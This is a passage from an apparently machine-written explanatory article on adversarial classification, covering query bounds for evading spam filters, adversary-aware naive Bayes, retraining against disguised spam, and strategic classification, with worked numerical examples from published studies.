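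Multi-line search repeats this test while narrowing the range of possible costs. Let C⁻ be the cost of the best disguise so far and C⁺ a cost at which the filter is known to block everything. The next cost to test is the geometric mean √(C⁺ · C⁻), and the search ends when C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε. The number of rounds, L, is

L = log₂ [ log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ], rounded up

where C⁻ and C⁺ have their starting values. For a starting ratio of 64 and ε = 0.1, log₂ 64 is 6 and log₂ 1.1 is about 0.1375. Their quotient is about 43.6, whose logarithm is 5.45, so L is 6. Each round replaces the ratio with its square root, so it falls from 64 to 8, 2.83, 1.68, 1.30, 1.14 and finally 1.07.

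The total number of queries is O(L · D). With 500 features there are 1,000 corners, so six rounds take at most 6,000 queries. For a linear filter, the starting message that passes shows which way to move each feature, and this can halve the number of queries.

Nelson and colleagues improved the bound to O(L + √L · D) by searching one direction for about √L steps before testing the others. Either the range of costs then shrinks a great deal or at least one direction is permanently eliminated. The improvement does not help in the example, where the explicit bound in their proof is 6,006 queries. It helps at much higher precision, such as ε = 0.0001, where L is 16 and the bound is about 9,000 queries instead of 16,000.

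An algorithm needs at least max(D, L) queries to guarantee a near-optimal disguise against every filter whose blocked set is convex. With fewer than D queries, the blocked test messages all lie in a flat slice of the feature space, and a much cheaper disguise could exist just outside that slice. Even a search along a single line needs at least L queries to narrow the range of costs.

### Why additive and multiplicative errors differ

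The spammer can also search for a disguise that costs at most a fixed amount η more than the minimum. The algorithm is nearly the same, but it tests the ordinary average of the two bounds instead of the geometric mean, and stops when they differ by at most η. Reaching an additive error of 1 from starting bounds of 1 and 64 also takes six rounds.

The two guarantees mean different things, though. An additive error of 1 is half the minimum if the cheapest disguise costs 2, but only 2% if it costs 50. If the spammer counts characters instead of words, an additive error of 1 is a much stricter requirement, while a factor of 1.1 stays the same. Adding a fixed charge to every message changes the factor but not the additive error. In the three-word example, a charge of 6 per message raises the cost of the greedy disguise from 9 to 15 and that of the cheapest from 6 to 12, so the factor falls from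 1.5 to 1.25 while the difference remains 3.

Additive error is more informative about a spammer's profit, because each extra unit of cost reduces the gain from delivery by one unit. Multiplicative error is easier to compare across cost scales, which is why theorems are usually stated in terms of it. It requires the minimum cost to be above zero, because no positive cost is within a fixed factor of zero.

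### Where near-optimal search becomes expensive

The efficient search depends on measuring the distance between the original message and the disguise by adding up the changes to each feature. If straight-line distance is used instead, the diamond becomes a ball, and the number of test points needed to surround it grows exponentially with the number of features, D. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for filters with a convex blocked set, every algorithm then needs at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1). For ε = 0.1, α is about 5.76, so 20 features require about 7 million queries and 100 features require more than 10³⁷. They found similar exponential bounds, for small enough ε, for other distances that give more weight to large changes, including the largest change to any one feature.

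This offers little protection against spam, because the number of edits to a message is a sum. It matters more for images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies attackers who see only a classifier's top label and must keep the change small, as measured by one of these two distances. In this setting, no efficient method can guarantee near-optimal results for every classifier with a convex blocked set, although an attack may still do well on particular classifiers.

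If the passed messages form the convex set, the corner test fails because the ball or diamond can touch that set anywhere along its surface. Nelson and colleagues instead used a method that takes random samples from the passed set and repeatedly cuts away the part that cannot contain a cheaper disguise. It needs on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but for 500 features D⁵ is about 3 × 10¹³, far more test messages than any spammer could send.

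### Combinations of linear filters

Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, studied filters made of several linear ones. Two are enough to produce the worst case described earlier. A linear filter can pass exactly one message by adding a point for every feature that differs from that message and blocking any score above zero. If two such filters pass different messages, a combined filter that accepts whatever either one passes will accept exactly two messages.

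Suppose there are 40 words and only two messages pass the filter. The one the spammer knows changes all 40 words, and the other changes 10. To get within a factor of less than 4 of the minimum, the spammer has to find the other message. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 words from 40, and each failed query eliminates one of them. If the other message always changes a quarter of the words, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of words, so polynomially many queries can't guarantee any fixed factor below 4.

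The same combination would be easy to evade if the features were continuous. The filter blocks a message only when both parts block it, so the blocked set is convex and multi-line search applies. With yes-or-no features, a spammer cannot get through by pushing a single feature far enough. Practical filters are not built to pass just two messages, so the example shows only that a guarantee for linear filters does not carry over to combinations of them.

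A defender can also combine several filters by choosing among them at random. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) found in *Lattice Climber Attack* that existing attacks do not suit such mixtures, and they designed a new attack with theoretical guarantees for linear classifiers with two labels.

### What a limit on queries does

A polynomial number of queries can still be too many. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe queries as a second burden on the spammer, in addition to the disguise itself, since each one uses resources and a large number arouses suspicion. The guarantees above don't account for this burden. A median of 261,000 queries makes little sense for a disguise used in a few thousand messages, but it might be worthwhile for a campaign of many millions.

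A spammer who runs out of queries during multi-line search still has a guarantee, though a weaker one. In the example with 500 features, 1,000 queries bring the disguise within a factor of 8 of the minimum, and 3,000 bring it within 1.68. Below 500 queries, the lower bound rules out any general guarantee better than the starting ratio of 64. Lowd and Meek's search also has a usable disguise at every stage, but it doesn't keep and update a lower bound on the minimum, so the spammer cannot tell how close the disguise is to that minimum.

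Both theories also let the spammer test any point in feature space, but a spammer has to send actual emails, and some combinations of features may not correspond to any email. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) compares learners who can construct their own queries with learners who can only ask for the labels of examples they already have. If only a share p of the examples lies on the rarer side of a linear rule, earlier results for examples spread evenly over a sphere show that r labels reveal on average only about p · r examples from that side, or about ten from a thousand labels when p = 1%. The 2025 paper proves a related lower bound for normally distributed examples. These results concern learning the whole rule, which is more than a spammer needs, but they show how much being able to construct messages can help.

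The spammer's task is easier if a linear filter reveals its score and not just its label. *Classifier Evasion* points out that D + 1 queries are then enough to work out every weight. In the three-word example, the spammer would need four messages, the original and three others that each add one of the words.

A training method can also make queries less useful. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) considers learning algorithms that usually produce accurate but easily fooled classifiers, with errors that vary in location depending on the training sample. If each point has only a small chance of being misclassified, an attacker needs many queries to find a particular classifier's errors. A spammer can therefore need many test messages to evade a filter even when many small changes to the spam would work.

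### What noisy answers do

All the searches above assume that the same message always gets the same answer. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when it doesn't. One wrong answer can permanently mislead multi-line search, because the search never returns to costs and directions it has discarded.

If errors are random and independent, the spammer can keep the guarantee by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, the spammer needs to send each of the example's 6,000 queries 21 times, or 126,000 queries in total, to have at least a 99% chance that all the majority answers are right.

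Cleverer methods might need fewer queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a paper about attacks on language models, proves that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information a single answer can reveal. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If 10% of answers are wrong, it carries at most 0.53 bits, so the minimum rises by a factor of 1.9. If 40% are wrong, the factor is 34. Random errors therefore protect a filter by themselves only if they are very frequent.

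Deliberate errors can do far more damage. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a learner estimates a function that is zero on one side of a boundary and rises steadily on the other. An adversary who falsifies a tiny fraction of the answers can make the function look like zero everywhere except in a small region. If that region takes up a share p of the space, the learner needs roughly 1/p queries just to find it. This bound does not apply directly to spam, because the learner is trying to estimate the function rather than find a cheap disguise.

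When a filter makes random decisions, a disguise may pass only some of the time, so the cheapest one that can pass may not be the best. If delivery is worth 20, a disguise that costs 6 and passes half the time earns 4 on average, while one that costs 9 and passes 90% of the time earns 9. *Classifier Evasion* proposed a measure that balances cost against the probability of success, but left open whether random filters provably require more queries. Madani and Vlajic (2019), in *Near-optimal Evasion of Randomized Convex-inducing Classifiers in Adversarial Environments*, later studied this problem for filters with one convex class.

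In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) used learning theory to prove that if a designer can efficiently learn a filter from labelled mail, an attacker can learn an accurate copy from the filter's decisions. If the filter picks one of two classifiers at random for each message, the copy's lowest possible error is Δ · min(p, 1 − p), where Δ is the share of messages on which the two classifiers disagree and p is the probability of using the first. With 10% disagreement and equal probabilities, the copy misclassifies at least 5% of messages. In their tests on Enron email, the benefit of randomizing shrank as the designer used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

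Vorobeychik and Li saw their theorem as a practical answer to which filters are easy to evade. But it measures how accurately a copy of the filter classifies ordinary mail, and an accurate copy may be useless for finding a disguise. For the filter that passes only two messages, a copy that blocks everything would almost always be right but would never reveal the cheaper of the two.

The filter may also change during the search. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to defeat a filter today would be useful tomorrow, and none of their guarantees covers a filter that retrains. According to *Classifier Evasion*, retraining the filter with all the spammer's queries labeled as spam may make evasion harder, but the filter may also start to block legitimate mail, because some of the queries resemble it.

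## How can a filter answer an optimal spammer without the full calculation?

In the three-word example, adding A and B gets the message past plain naive Bayes. The score ends up 1 below the threshold, or 0.1 in log-odds, so the estimated odds of spam are e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90 times the odds required to block the message. A designer who expects spammers to add these words can calculate more accurate odds, because much of the spam that contains A and B started out without them.

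### The sum over possible originals

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues derived changes only one quantity in naive Bayes. Spammers do not alter legitimate mail or the overall share of spam, so those estimates stay as they are. They do change how often a given message turns up in spam. If x′ is the message as it arrives, the new probability is:

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that an optimal spammer would turn into x′

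The probabilities on the right come from naive Bayes trained on untampered mail. A message counts as its own original if the spammer would have left it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because it is not worth disguising. The filter then compares the new odds with the same threshold as before.

The full calculation is difficult because a message can have so many originals. If a message contains 100 different words and the spammer may have added any of them, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible originals. Even if the spammer can add at most 19 words, more than 10²⁰ remain, and the filter would have to solve the spammer's optimization problem for each one to see whether the result is x′.

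### Ruling out originals

An optimal spammer makes no unnecessary changes to a message, so if the filter undoes any single change in an optimal disguise, plain naive Bayes must block the result. Dalvi and colleagues state this as a lemma. When the filter looks for words a spammer may have added, it can therefore ignore any word whose removal still leaves a passing message. Suppose a message contains the words A, B and C and scores 10 below the threshold. Removing only A or only C leaves it 1 below, and removing only B leaves it 8 below. The message still passes in each case, so an optimal spammer added none of the three.

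The main theorem concerns partial disguises. Suppose the lowest-cost disguise for a message makes five changes, and a second message already has two of them. The lowest-cost disguise for the second message is then the other three changes. If a lower-cost way to finish existed, the spammer could make the first two changes to the original message and finish the same way, for less than the supposed minimum. This step assumes that making a change directly never costs more than making it in stages.

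The theorem is most useful for ruling out changes. The filter undoes one change, runs the spammer's search on the result and checks whether the search leads back to x′. If it doesn't, that change cannot be part of any optimal disguise that ends in x′, either alone or combined with other changes. For the message with 100 words, the filter needs at most 100 searches to find every word that an optimal spammer could have added.

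A message that contains B and C but not A shows why the lemma is not enough. Its score is 1 below the threshold, and naive Bayes would block it if either word were removed, so the lemma rules out neither word. Without B, the message has a gap of 1, and the spammer's lowest-cost fix is to put B back at a cost of 2. Without C, the gap is 8, and the spammer would add A at a cost of 4 instead of C at a cost of 5. That would produce a different message from the one the filter received, so the filter can rule out C as an added word, and therefore also the original that contained neither B nor C.

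### Bounds that settle the label

Knowing which words the spammer could have added does not tell the filter which combinations to count. Dalvi and colleagues avoid checking the combinations by bounding the sum from both sides. For each surviving word i, let rᵢ be the probability in spam of the message without that word, divided by the probability in spam of x′ itself. If S is the sum over all altered originals, measured in the same units, then:

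sum of all rᵢ ≤ S ≤ product of all (1 + rᵢ) − 1

The lower bound counts only the originals that differ from x′ by one word, all of which the searches have confirmed. The upper bound counts every combination of surviving words, including some that an optimal spammer would have disguised differently. (The paper's printed upper bound lacks a factor of P(x′ | spam), which drops out when everything is measured relative to x′.)

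For the disguise A+B, both words survive. Each occurs in 10% of spam, so a message without one of them is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely in spam as the same message with it.

| Original contains | Gap | Cheapest disguise | Probability in spam, relative to x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 8 | add A, cost 4 | 9 |
| A only | 1 | add B, cost 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 10 | add A and B, cost 6 | 81 |

The altered originals add up to 99, and the possibility that the message is spam that contained A and B from the start adds 1. The true odds are therefore 100 times the plain naive Bayes estimate, or about 90 times the threshold, so the filter blocks the message.

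The filter could have reached the same decision without the last row. The lower bound is 9 + 9 = 18, and adding 1 for unaltered spam gives 19 × 0.90, or about 17 times the threshold. The upper bound is (1 + 9)(1 + 9) − 1 = 99, which is exact in this case.

The upper bound can also be much too high. Suppose the example has a fourth word that lowers the score by 10 at a cost of 5. A spammer who starts with neither A nor B now adds that word instead, but one who starts with only one of A and B still adds the other of the pair. The true sum falls to 18, the same as the lower bound, while the upper bound stays at 99. The gap between the bounds grows quickly with the number of surviving words. With ten words like these, the lower bound is 90 and the upper bound is almost ten billion.

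The filter can safely block a message if the lower bound puts the odds above the threshold, and safely pass it if the upper bound puts them below. If the threshold falls between the two bounds, the filter can check the combinations one by one, provided there are few surviving words. Dalvi and colleagues used only the lower bound in their experiments and found that it worked well.

When the spammer only adds words, and those words each occur in less than half of legitimate mail, the lower bound always gives the same label as the full sum. If a word survives the searches, plain naive Bayes blocks the message without it, so that original has spam odds above the threshold. The disguised version, which includes the word, is less common in legitimate mail than the original. The filter compares the original's probability in spam with this smaller probability, which raises the odds further, so one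 surviving word is enough to block the message. If no word survives, there are no altered originals and both bounds are zero.

Replacing words is different, because the replacement may be much more common in legitimate mail than the original word. Suppose "free" makes up 0.4% of the words in spam and 0.05% of those in legitimate mail, while "available" makes up 0.1% and 0.2%. Replacing "free" with "available" divides the odds that the message is spam by 16, so a message that started at twice the threshold ends at one eighth of it. The original message is 4 times as likely in spam as the disguised version, so counting both multiplies the odds by 1 + 4 = 5, which raises them to 0.625 of the threshold. The filter has found the right original but still passes the message, because "available" is so common in legitimate mail.

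### The 2004 experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on two email collections using ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the filter on each tenth of the mail after training it on the rest. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages.

The simulated spammer either added words, with a penalty set per word or by word length, or swapped in synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For synonym swaps, the filter represented a message as a sequence of word positions, so repeated words counted more than once. In the Ling-Spam results below, each cell gives the number of spam messages missed, followed by the number of legitimate messages blocked.

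| Filter and alteration | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, none | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, priced by length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, priced by length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
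| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When the spammer added words, the adversary-aware filter missed almost exactly as much spam as naive Bayes had missed before any tampering. This is expected from the argument about surviving words. The filter catches the disguised messages, and most of the spam it still misses would have passed naive Bayes without any added words.

Synonym substitutions were harder to counter. At the mildest penalty, they got 314 more messages past naive Bayes, and the adversary-aware filter prevented 244 of those additional misses. The remaining 70 are probably due in part to replacements that are common in legitimate mail, like "available" in the example.

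The filter's average utility, where 1 would be perfect, depends heavily on a few legitimate messages. At the harshest penalty, the average calculated from the table is 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter facing added words and 0.54 for naive Bayes facing no adversary. Almost all of the difference comes from one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked, which carried a penalty of 1,000. One message in 2,412 is weak evidence that the new filter generally makes fewer such errors.

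On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, naive Bayes had negative utility against the spammer. A filter that let every message through, including all 789 spam messages, would have a utility of −0.10. The adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, leaving out the overall share of spam because it differs so much between the two datasets. The results were only slightly worse than when the filters were trained on Email-Data.

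With these shortcuts, the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average in all three settings, on 2004 hardware. When the spammer's changes were penalized per character, the filter was about a hundred times faster than the spammer. The spammer had to search for disguises for messages far above the threshold, while the filter only had to consider a few possible originals, all with fairly low scores.

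Ling-Spam may make any filter look better than it would on ordinary email. Androutsopoulos and colleagues, who assembled it, acknowledged that its linguistics list is more specialised than most people's email. A legitimate message full of linguistic terms is likely to pass by such a wide margin that removing any single word would not get it blocked, so the adversary-aware filter would not treat it as possible disguised spam. Ordinary mail that scores closer to the threshold could more easily be mistaken for disguised spam.

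### What the test left out

The spammer in these experiments did what the filter assumed. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton pointed out in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* that the spammer bases the attack on plain naive Bayes rather than the adaptive filter actually in use. Even when Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds, their spammer kept modelling the filter as naive Bayes. The results therefore measure how well the filter undoes a disguise it can predict, and give little evidence of how it would perform against spammers who choose their words greedily or have heard about the new filter.

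A spammer who knew about the adversary-aware filter could get past it by sending the original message undisguised. In the three-word example, that message has a gap of 10, and plain naive Bayes blocks it at 2.7 times the threshold. The adversary-aware filter assumes that an optimal spammer would have disguised it at a cost of 6 and earned 14, so nobody would send it as spam in its present form. No other original leads to it either, because every optimal disguise passes naive Bayes. The sum over possible originals is therefore zero, and the filter passes the message. The spammer's best reply is to change nothing, which earns 20 instead of 14.

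The same reasoning applies to the Ling-Spam test. At the mildest penalty, naive Bayes caught 387 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered. All 481 got through once the spammer added words, so the spammer could disguise each of the 387 for less than delivery was worth. The formula therefore gives each of them zero probability of arriving unaltered. If the spammer had stopped disguising messages, the adversary-aware filter would have let all 387 through.

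This is also why the filter has a good record on legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues observed that the spammer's manipulations can help the filter avoid false alarms, because a message that looks like undisguised spam is now more likely to be legitimate. That inference is sound if the spammer always plays optimally. But some real spammers will not bother with a disguise, so the filter lets through the most obvious spam to avoid blocking one or two legitimate messages.

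### Sampling the originals

The formula is brittle because it treats the spammer's choice as certain. Naveiro and colleagues kept the sum but weighted each original by the probability that the spammer would turn it into x′. The lemma and the theorem then no longer apply, because they require knowing exactly what the spammer would do. The filter has to estimate each weight by simulating the spammer many times with different costs and beliefs.

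Even if the spammer adds at most two words, a 100-word message has 5,051 possible originals, including the message itself. Naveiro and colleagues used 1,000 simulations for each original in their timing tests. At that rate, classifying one email takes about five million simulations.

A filter can avoid the full calculation by drawing a random sample of possible originals in proportion to their probability in spam. It finds the fraction of the sample that an optimal spammer would turn into the received message, x′, and multiplies that fraction by the total probability of all possible originals. For example, if x′ contains B and C, its four possible originals have relative probabilities of 1, 9, 9 and 81, or 100 in total. An optimal spammer would produce x′ only from x′ itself and from the message with C alone, so the correct result is 10. About one draw in ten picks one of those two, and an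 estimate from 100 draws is typically off by about 3. The filter needs a result of only 1.1 to block the message, so a rough estimate is good enough.

The filter can also stop early. Naveiro and colleagues let it block a message as soon as the running estimate exceeded the required value by two estimated standard deviations. They tested this on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word. The full sum gave 91.9% accuracy. Samples half as large as the set of originals gave 90.5%, and the median message took half as long. The average speedup was larger, at 5.3 times, because the filter could stop after a few draws for some messages. With samples one tenth as large as the set, accuracy fell to 84.1% and the share of spam missed rose from 17.7% to 37.0%. The share of legitimate mail blocked did not rise, probably because a noisy estimate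 seldom exceeds the required value by enough to block a message.

With two added words and half-sized samples, the sampling filter missed 5.7% of the spam in Ling-Spam, while plain naive Bayes missed all of it. On the Enron collection, plain naive Bayes again missed all the spam. The sampling filter missed 30.5% and blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail, far more than most people would accept from a filter that hides or deletes what it blocks.

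*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for sampling possible originals without listing them all. It draws a message from a model of ordinary mail, simulates what an attacker would do to it, and keeps the draw only if the result matches the message that arrived. The filter averages its predictions for the originals it has kept. This works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, while the earlier sum needs one that models how often each message occurs. Exact matches become very rare when there are many features, so the method accepts near matches on a few summary statistics instead. Even that is slow for large problems, so the researchers simulated the attacks during training instead of while the filter is running.

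## How can a filter be trained against evasion when the exact problem is too large?

The adversary-aware filter of 2004 corrects the scores of a finished filter and is designed for spammers who respond to plain naive Bayes. A designer can instead choose the filter's weights by considering how spammers would respond to each candidate filter. This also avoids the weakness that let undisguised spam through, because the designer would count a filter with that weakness as a bad choice.

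### Two nested problems

Let w stand for the filter's weights and D(w, x) for the message that a spammer sends in place of x when the weights are w. If x already passes, or no disguise is worth its cost, D(w, x) is x itself. The filter's adversarial risk on its training mail is:

R(w) = the sum of loss(w, x) over legitimate messages x + the sum of loss(w, D(w, x)) over spam messages x + penalty(w)

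The loss measures how badly the filter does on a message. The penalty discourages weights that only fit quirks of the training mail. The designer seeks the w with the lowest R(w), which is the filter's best opening move in a Stackelberg game. Li and Vorobeychik treat each spam message in the training mail as a separate spammer, who would prefer to send exactly that message and changes it only because of the filter.

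The two optimisations are nested. To compute R(w) for a single candidate filter, the designer must search for a disguise for every spam message, so trying 1,000 candidates on 10,000 spam messages takes ten million searches.

The risk also jumps as the weights change. In the three-word example, A lowers the score by 9, and the spammer adds A and B to close a gap of 10. If the designer reduces A's effect to 8, A and B still just close the gap. At 7.9 they fall short, so the spammer switches to B and C, and the message looks more legitimate to the stricter filter, scoring 1 below the threshold instead of exactly on it. Training methods usually follow the slope of the loss, which does not indicate that such a jump is near. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that nested problems of this kind are NP-hard even if every objective and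 constraint is linear.

### Exact solutions for a few dozen words

Li and Vorobeychik turned the nested problem into one large mixed-integer program for linear filters with yes-or-no features. The program lists the possible disguises and has two sets of yes-or-no variables. One records which disguise each spammer uses, and the other, r, records which disguises the filter passes. For every spammer and every disguise a, a constraint requires:

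cost of the chosen disguise ≤ cost of a + M · (1 − r(a))

If the filter passes a, the last term vanishes and the spammer's choice can cost no more than a does. If the filter blocks a, M is so large that the constraint has no effect. Together these constraints force each spammer to use the lowest-cost disguise that passes, or to send the original message if that disguise exceeds the spammer's budget.

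With just thirty words, a spammer can choose among more than a billion disguises, so the full program is far too large to write down. Li and Vorobeychik shrink it by grouping the spam into 100 clusters and using the average message of each cluster to represent one spammer. They also use constraint generation, which starts with a few random disguises and finds the best filter against them. It then computes how each spammer would respond to that filter, adds the new disguises to the list and solves the program again, repeating until no spammer has a new response.

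The method is not guaranteed to find the best filter. The 2018 version of the work calls the result optimal, but in 2014 Li and Vorobeychik said that the process converges on a "locally optimal solution". When it stops, the program has the right responses to the final filter, but it may have overestimated the loss from filters it rejected. If the spammer's preferred disguise against one of those filters is missing from the list, the program uses another, which may pass by a larger margin and so cause a larger loss. For spammers who want the disguise that changes their message least, the responses also come from a version of Lowd and Meek's search, so they are only approximate.

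The method also requires the penalty to be the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero and so selects the words that the filter uses. The limit of a few dozen words is also a handicap. On Enron email, Li and Vorobeychik trained several kinds of filter with between 5 and 1,000 features and measured their errors with and without simulated evasion. The best number of features tended to be larger when spammers were evading the filter, so a designer who cuts the vocabulary to make the program solvable may produce a filter that is easier to evade. Merging words that a spammer can swap, such as "money" and "cash", into a single feature reduces the number of features with less of this risk, and it made the filters noticeably harder to evade.

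### Retraining on the disguises found so far

A simpler approach is to show the filter the disguises that defeat it and train it again. Kantchelian and colleagues had done this with tree ensembles. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned the idea into a general algorithm, called RAD, and analysed it:

1. Train a filter on the original mail.
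2. For each original spam message, compute the spammer's response to this filter.
3. Add every new response to the training mail, labelled as spam, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Train again on the enlarged collection, and repeat until no response is new.

The algorithm works with any training method and any model of the spammer, whether that model is an optimiser, a heuristic or a rule fitted to what people did. It must eventually stop if there are finitely many possible messages. In the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

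In the three-word example, the spammer first adds A and B. If retraining cuts A's credit to 7, this disguise fails and the spammer moves to B and C, and then to A and C after C's credit has also dropped to 7. If retraining then cuts A and C to 4 each, only all three words together close the gap, at a cost of 11, which is still less than the 20 that delivery is worth. Once B's credit falls to 1, the three words lower the score by only 9 and the spammer gives up. Retraining also hurts legitimate mail, because a legitimate message that contains all three words now has only 9 points taken off its score instead of 20.

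RAD does not minimise adversarial risk directly, but its training loss is an upper bound on it. Let w* be the final filter and T(w*) its total loss on the enlarged collection, including the penalty. Because the last round produced no new disguise, every spammer's response to w* is already in the collection. Losses are never negative, so removing all the other versions of each spam message can only lower the total, and what remains is exactly R(w*). Therefore:

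lowest possible R ≤ R(w*) ≤ T(w*)

This argument holds even if w* is not the best filter for its training mail, so it also covers a neural network whose training stopped short of the optimum. If T(w*) is small, the filter is safe on the training mail against the spammer in the model, but if T(w*) is large, the designer learns little, because T adds up the loss on every past disguise. Five versions of a message with a loss of 0.1 each add 0.5 to T, although the spammer will send only one of them.

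The extra copies also raise the share of spam in the training mail, which can push the filter towards blocking more legitimate messages. One correction is to give each copy less weight, but Li and colleagues note that the bound then no longer holds. If each of five versions counts for a fifth, a disguise that gets through with a loss of 1 may add only 0.2 to the total.

**When the disguises are approximate.** The bound assumes that the algorithm finds each spammer's true response. If it uses a search that settles for a disguise at twice the minimum cost, real spammers may find a better one that the filter has never seen, and the guarantee is gone. Li and colleagues rescued part of it for the search with random restarts described earlier. Let B be the number of spam messages and q the probability that the search misses the best disguise. With probability at least 1 − p, the lowest possible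 number of errors (plus the penalty) exceeds T by at most:

δ = B · q + [√(ln²p − 8 · B · q · ln p) − ln p] / 2

For 1,000 spam messages, a miss rate q of 1% and p = 0.05, δ is about 19, so the allowance is nearly 2% of the spam. More restarts lower q. But training against one search may produce the kind of filter on which that search fails, so the designer needs to measure q on the final filter.

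On Enron email with 30 yes-or-no features, RAD's F-measure was nearly as high as the integer program's, and RAD ran much faster. The F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM), which separates spam from legitimate mail with as wide a margin as possible, was far easier to evade. RAD also handled 2,000 features, and its results there barely changed as disguises became easier for the spammer. This held for logistic regression, SVMs and a neural network with three hidden layers.

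Without retraining, the neural network was harder to evade than the linear filters when the filters used word frequencies, but easier when they used yes-or-no features. Li and colleagues report that retraining never made a filter significantly worse on unaltered data, but their main test of this used images of handwritten digits. That is weak reassurance for email, where the likely harm is that more legitimate mail gets blocked.

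### Costs that make the problem easy

The integer program and RAD work with almost any cost function, but neither is guaranteed to produce a nearly optimal filter in reasonable time. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked in *Strategic Classification* which cost functions would allow such a guarantee. In their game, a designer publishes a classifier, and everyone being classified can then alter their data at a cost. Legitimate senders do this too, since they also want their mail delivered. Being accepted instead of rejected raises each sender's payoff by 2.

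With general costs the problem is NP-hard, even when the designer knows the right label for every message and no learning is involved. The proof uses only two costs of changing one message into another: 1.5, which is low enough that a sender will make the change to get accepted, and 2.5, which is too high. When the classifier accepts a message, it also lets in every message that can be changed into it at the lower cost, so the designer has to choose a set of accepted messages that lets in the right ones. Hardt and colleagues encoded a standard hard logic problem in the pattern of which changes have the lower cost. Their theorem is about getting within 1/N^η of the best accuracy, where N is the number of possible messages and η is any positive constant. This margin shrinks as N grows, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always comes within one percentage point of the best accuracy.

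The problem becomes easy if costs are separable, meaning that the cost of changing x into y has the form:

cost(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

The sender's loss from disguising a message has two parts, one that depends only on the disguised message and one that depends only on the original. For spam, suppose each message has some value to the spammer if it arrives, and the loss is whatever value the disguise destroys. Removing a link to a malicious website, for example, makes a message worth much less.

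A single threshold on c₂ is then enough. For any filter, the passing message with the lowest c₂ is the easiest to imitate, so any sender who can imitate some passing message can imitate this one. A filter that passes every message with at least that value of c₂ therefore lets the same senders through. The designer only has to choose the threshold, and with m labelled messages there are at most m + 1 thresholds to compare.

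Suppose three spam messages would be worth 9, 8 and 6 to a spammer, and three legitimate ones would be worth 1, 2 and 4. A filter that passes everything worth at most 5 sorts these messages correctly if nobody edits them, but the sender of the spam worth 6 can give up 1 unit of value and get through. If the limit is 3, that sender would have to give up 3 units, which is more than delivery is worth, so all the spam stays out. The legitimate message worth 4 then gets through only if its sender gives up 1 unit to edit it.

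Hardt and colleagues proved that this method comes within any chosen margin of the best possible accuracy, given enough labelled examples. Their formula requires roughly 400,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points with 95% probability, though such worst-case figures usually far exceed what is needed in practice. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to senders who value acceptance to different degrees.

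Many natural spam costs are not separable. If changing x into y and changing y back into x both have a positive cost, no functions c₁ and c₂ fit, because c₂(y) would have to be both higher and lower than c₂(x). The theorem therefore doesn't cover a spammer whose cost rises with each word added and each word removed. Hardt and colleagues extended their method to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions. Any cost function on a finite set of messages can be written this way, but k may be enormous, and the running time for m examples grows as m^k, which is a billion steps for 1,000 examples and k = 3.

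Sundaram and colleagues studied linear filters with non-separable costs based on the distance between messages. They found that when all senders face the same costs, training takes polynomial time if every spammer wants delivery more than any legitimate sender does. This condition covers the usual picture of spam, in which only spammers disguise their messages. With arbitrary preferences, training is NP-hard.

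Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 features and assigned a rough cost to changing each one. The cost was high for removing links or phone numbers and for gaining followers, and low for adding words or capital letters.

In a further experiment, the designer's model of the senders' costs was deliberately wrong. The simulated senders' true costs had different weights and an additional, non-separable term for the squared size of the change. The method still beat a linear SVM once senders made even small changes to their reviews.

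The experiment mainly shows that the method tolerates errors in the relative costs of features. The paper also presents it as a test of what happens when people game the classifier more or less than the theory predicts, but the evidence for that is weaker. To vary the amount of gaming, the researchers rescaled the assumed costs along with the true ones, so the designer in effect knew how far senders would go.

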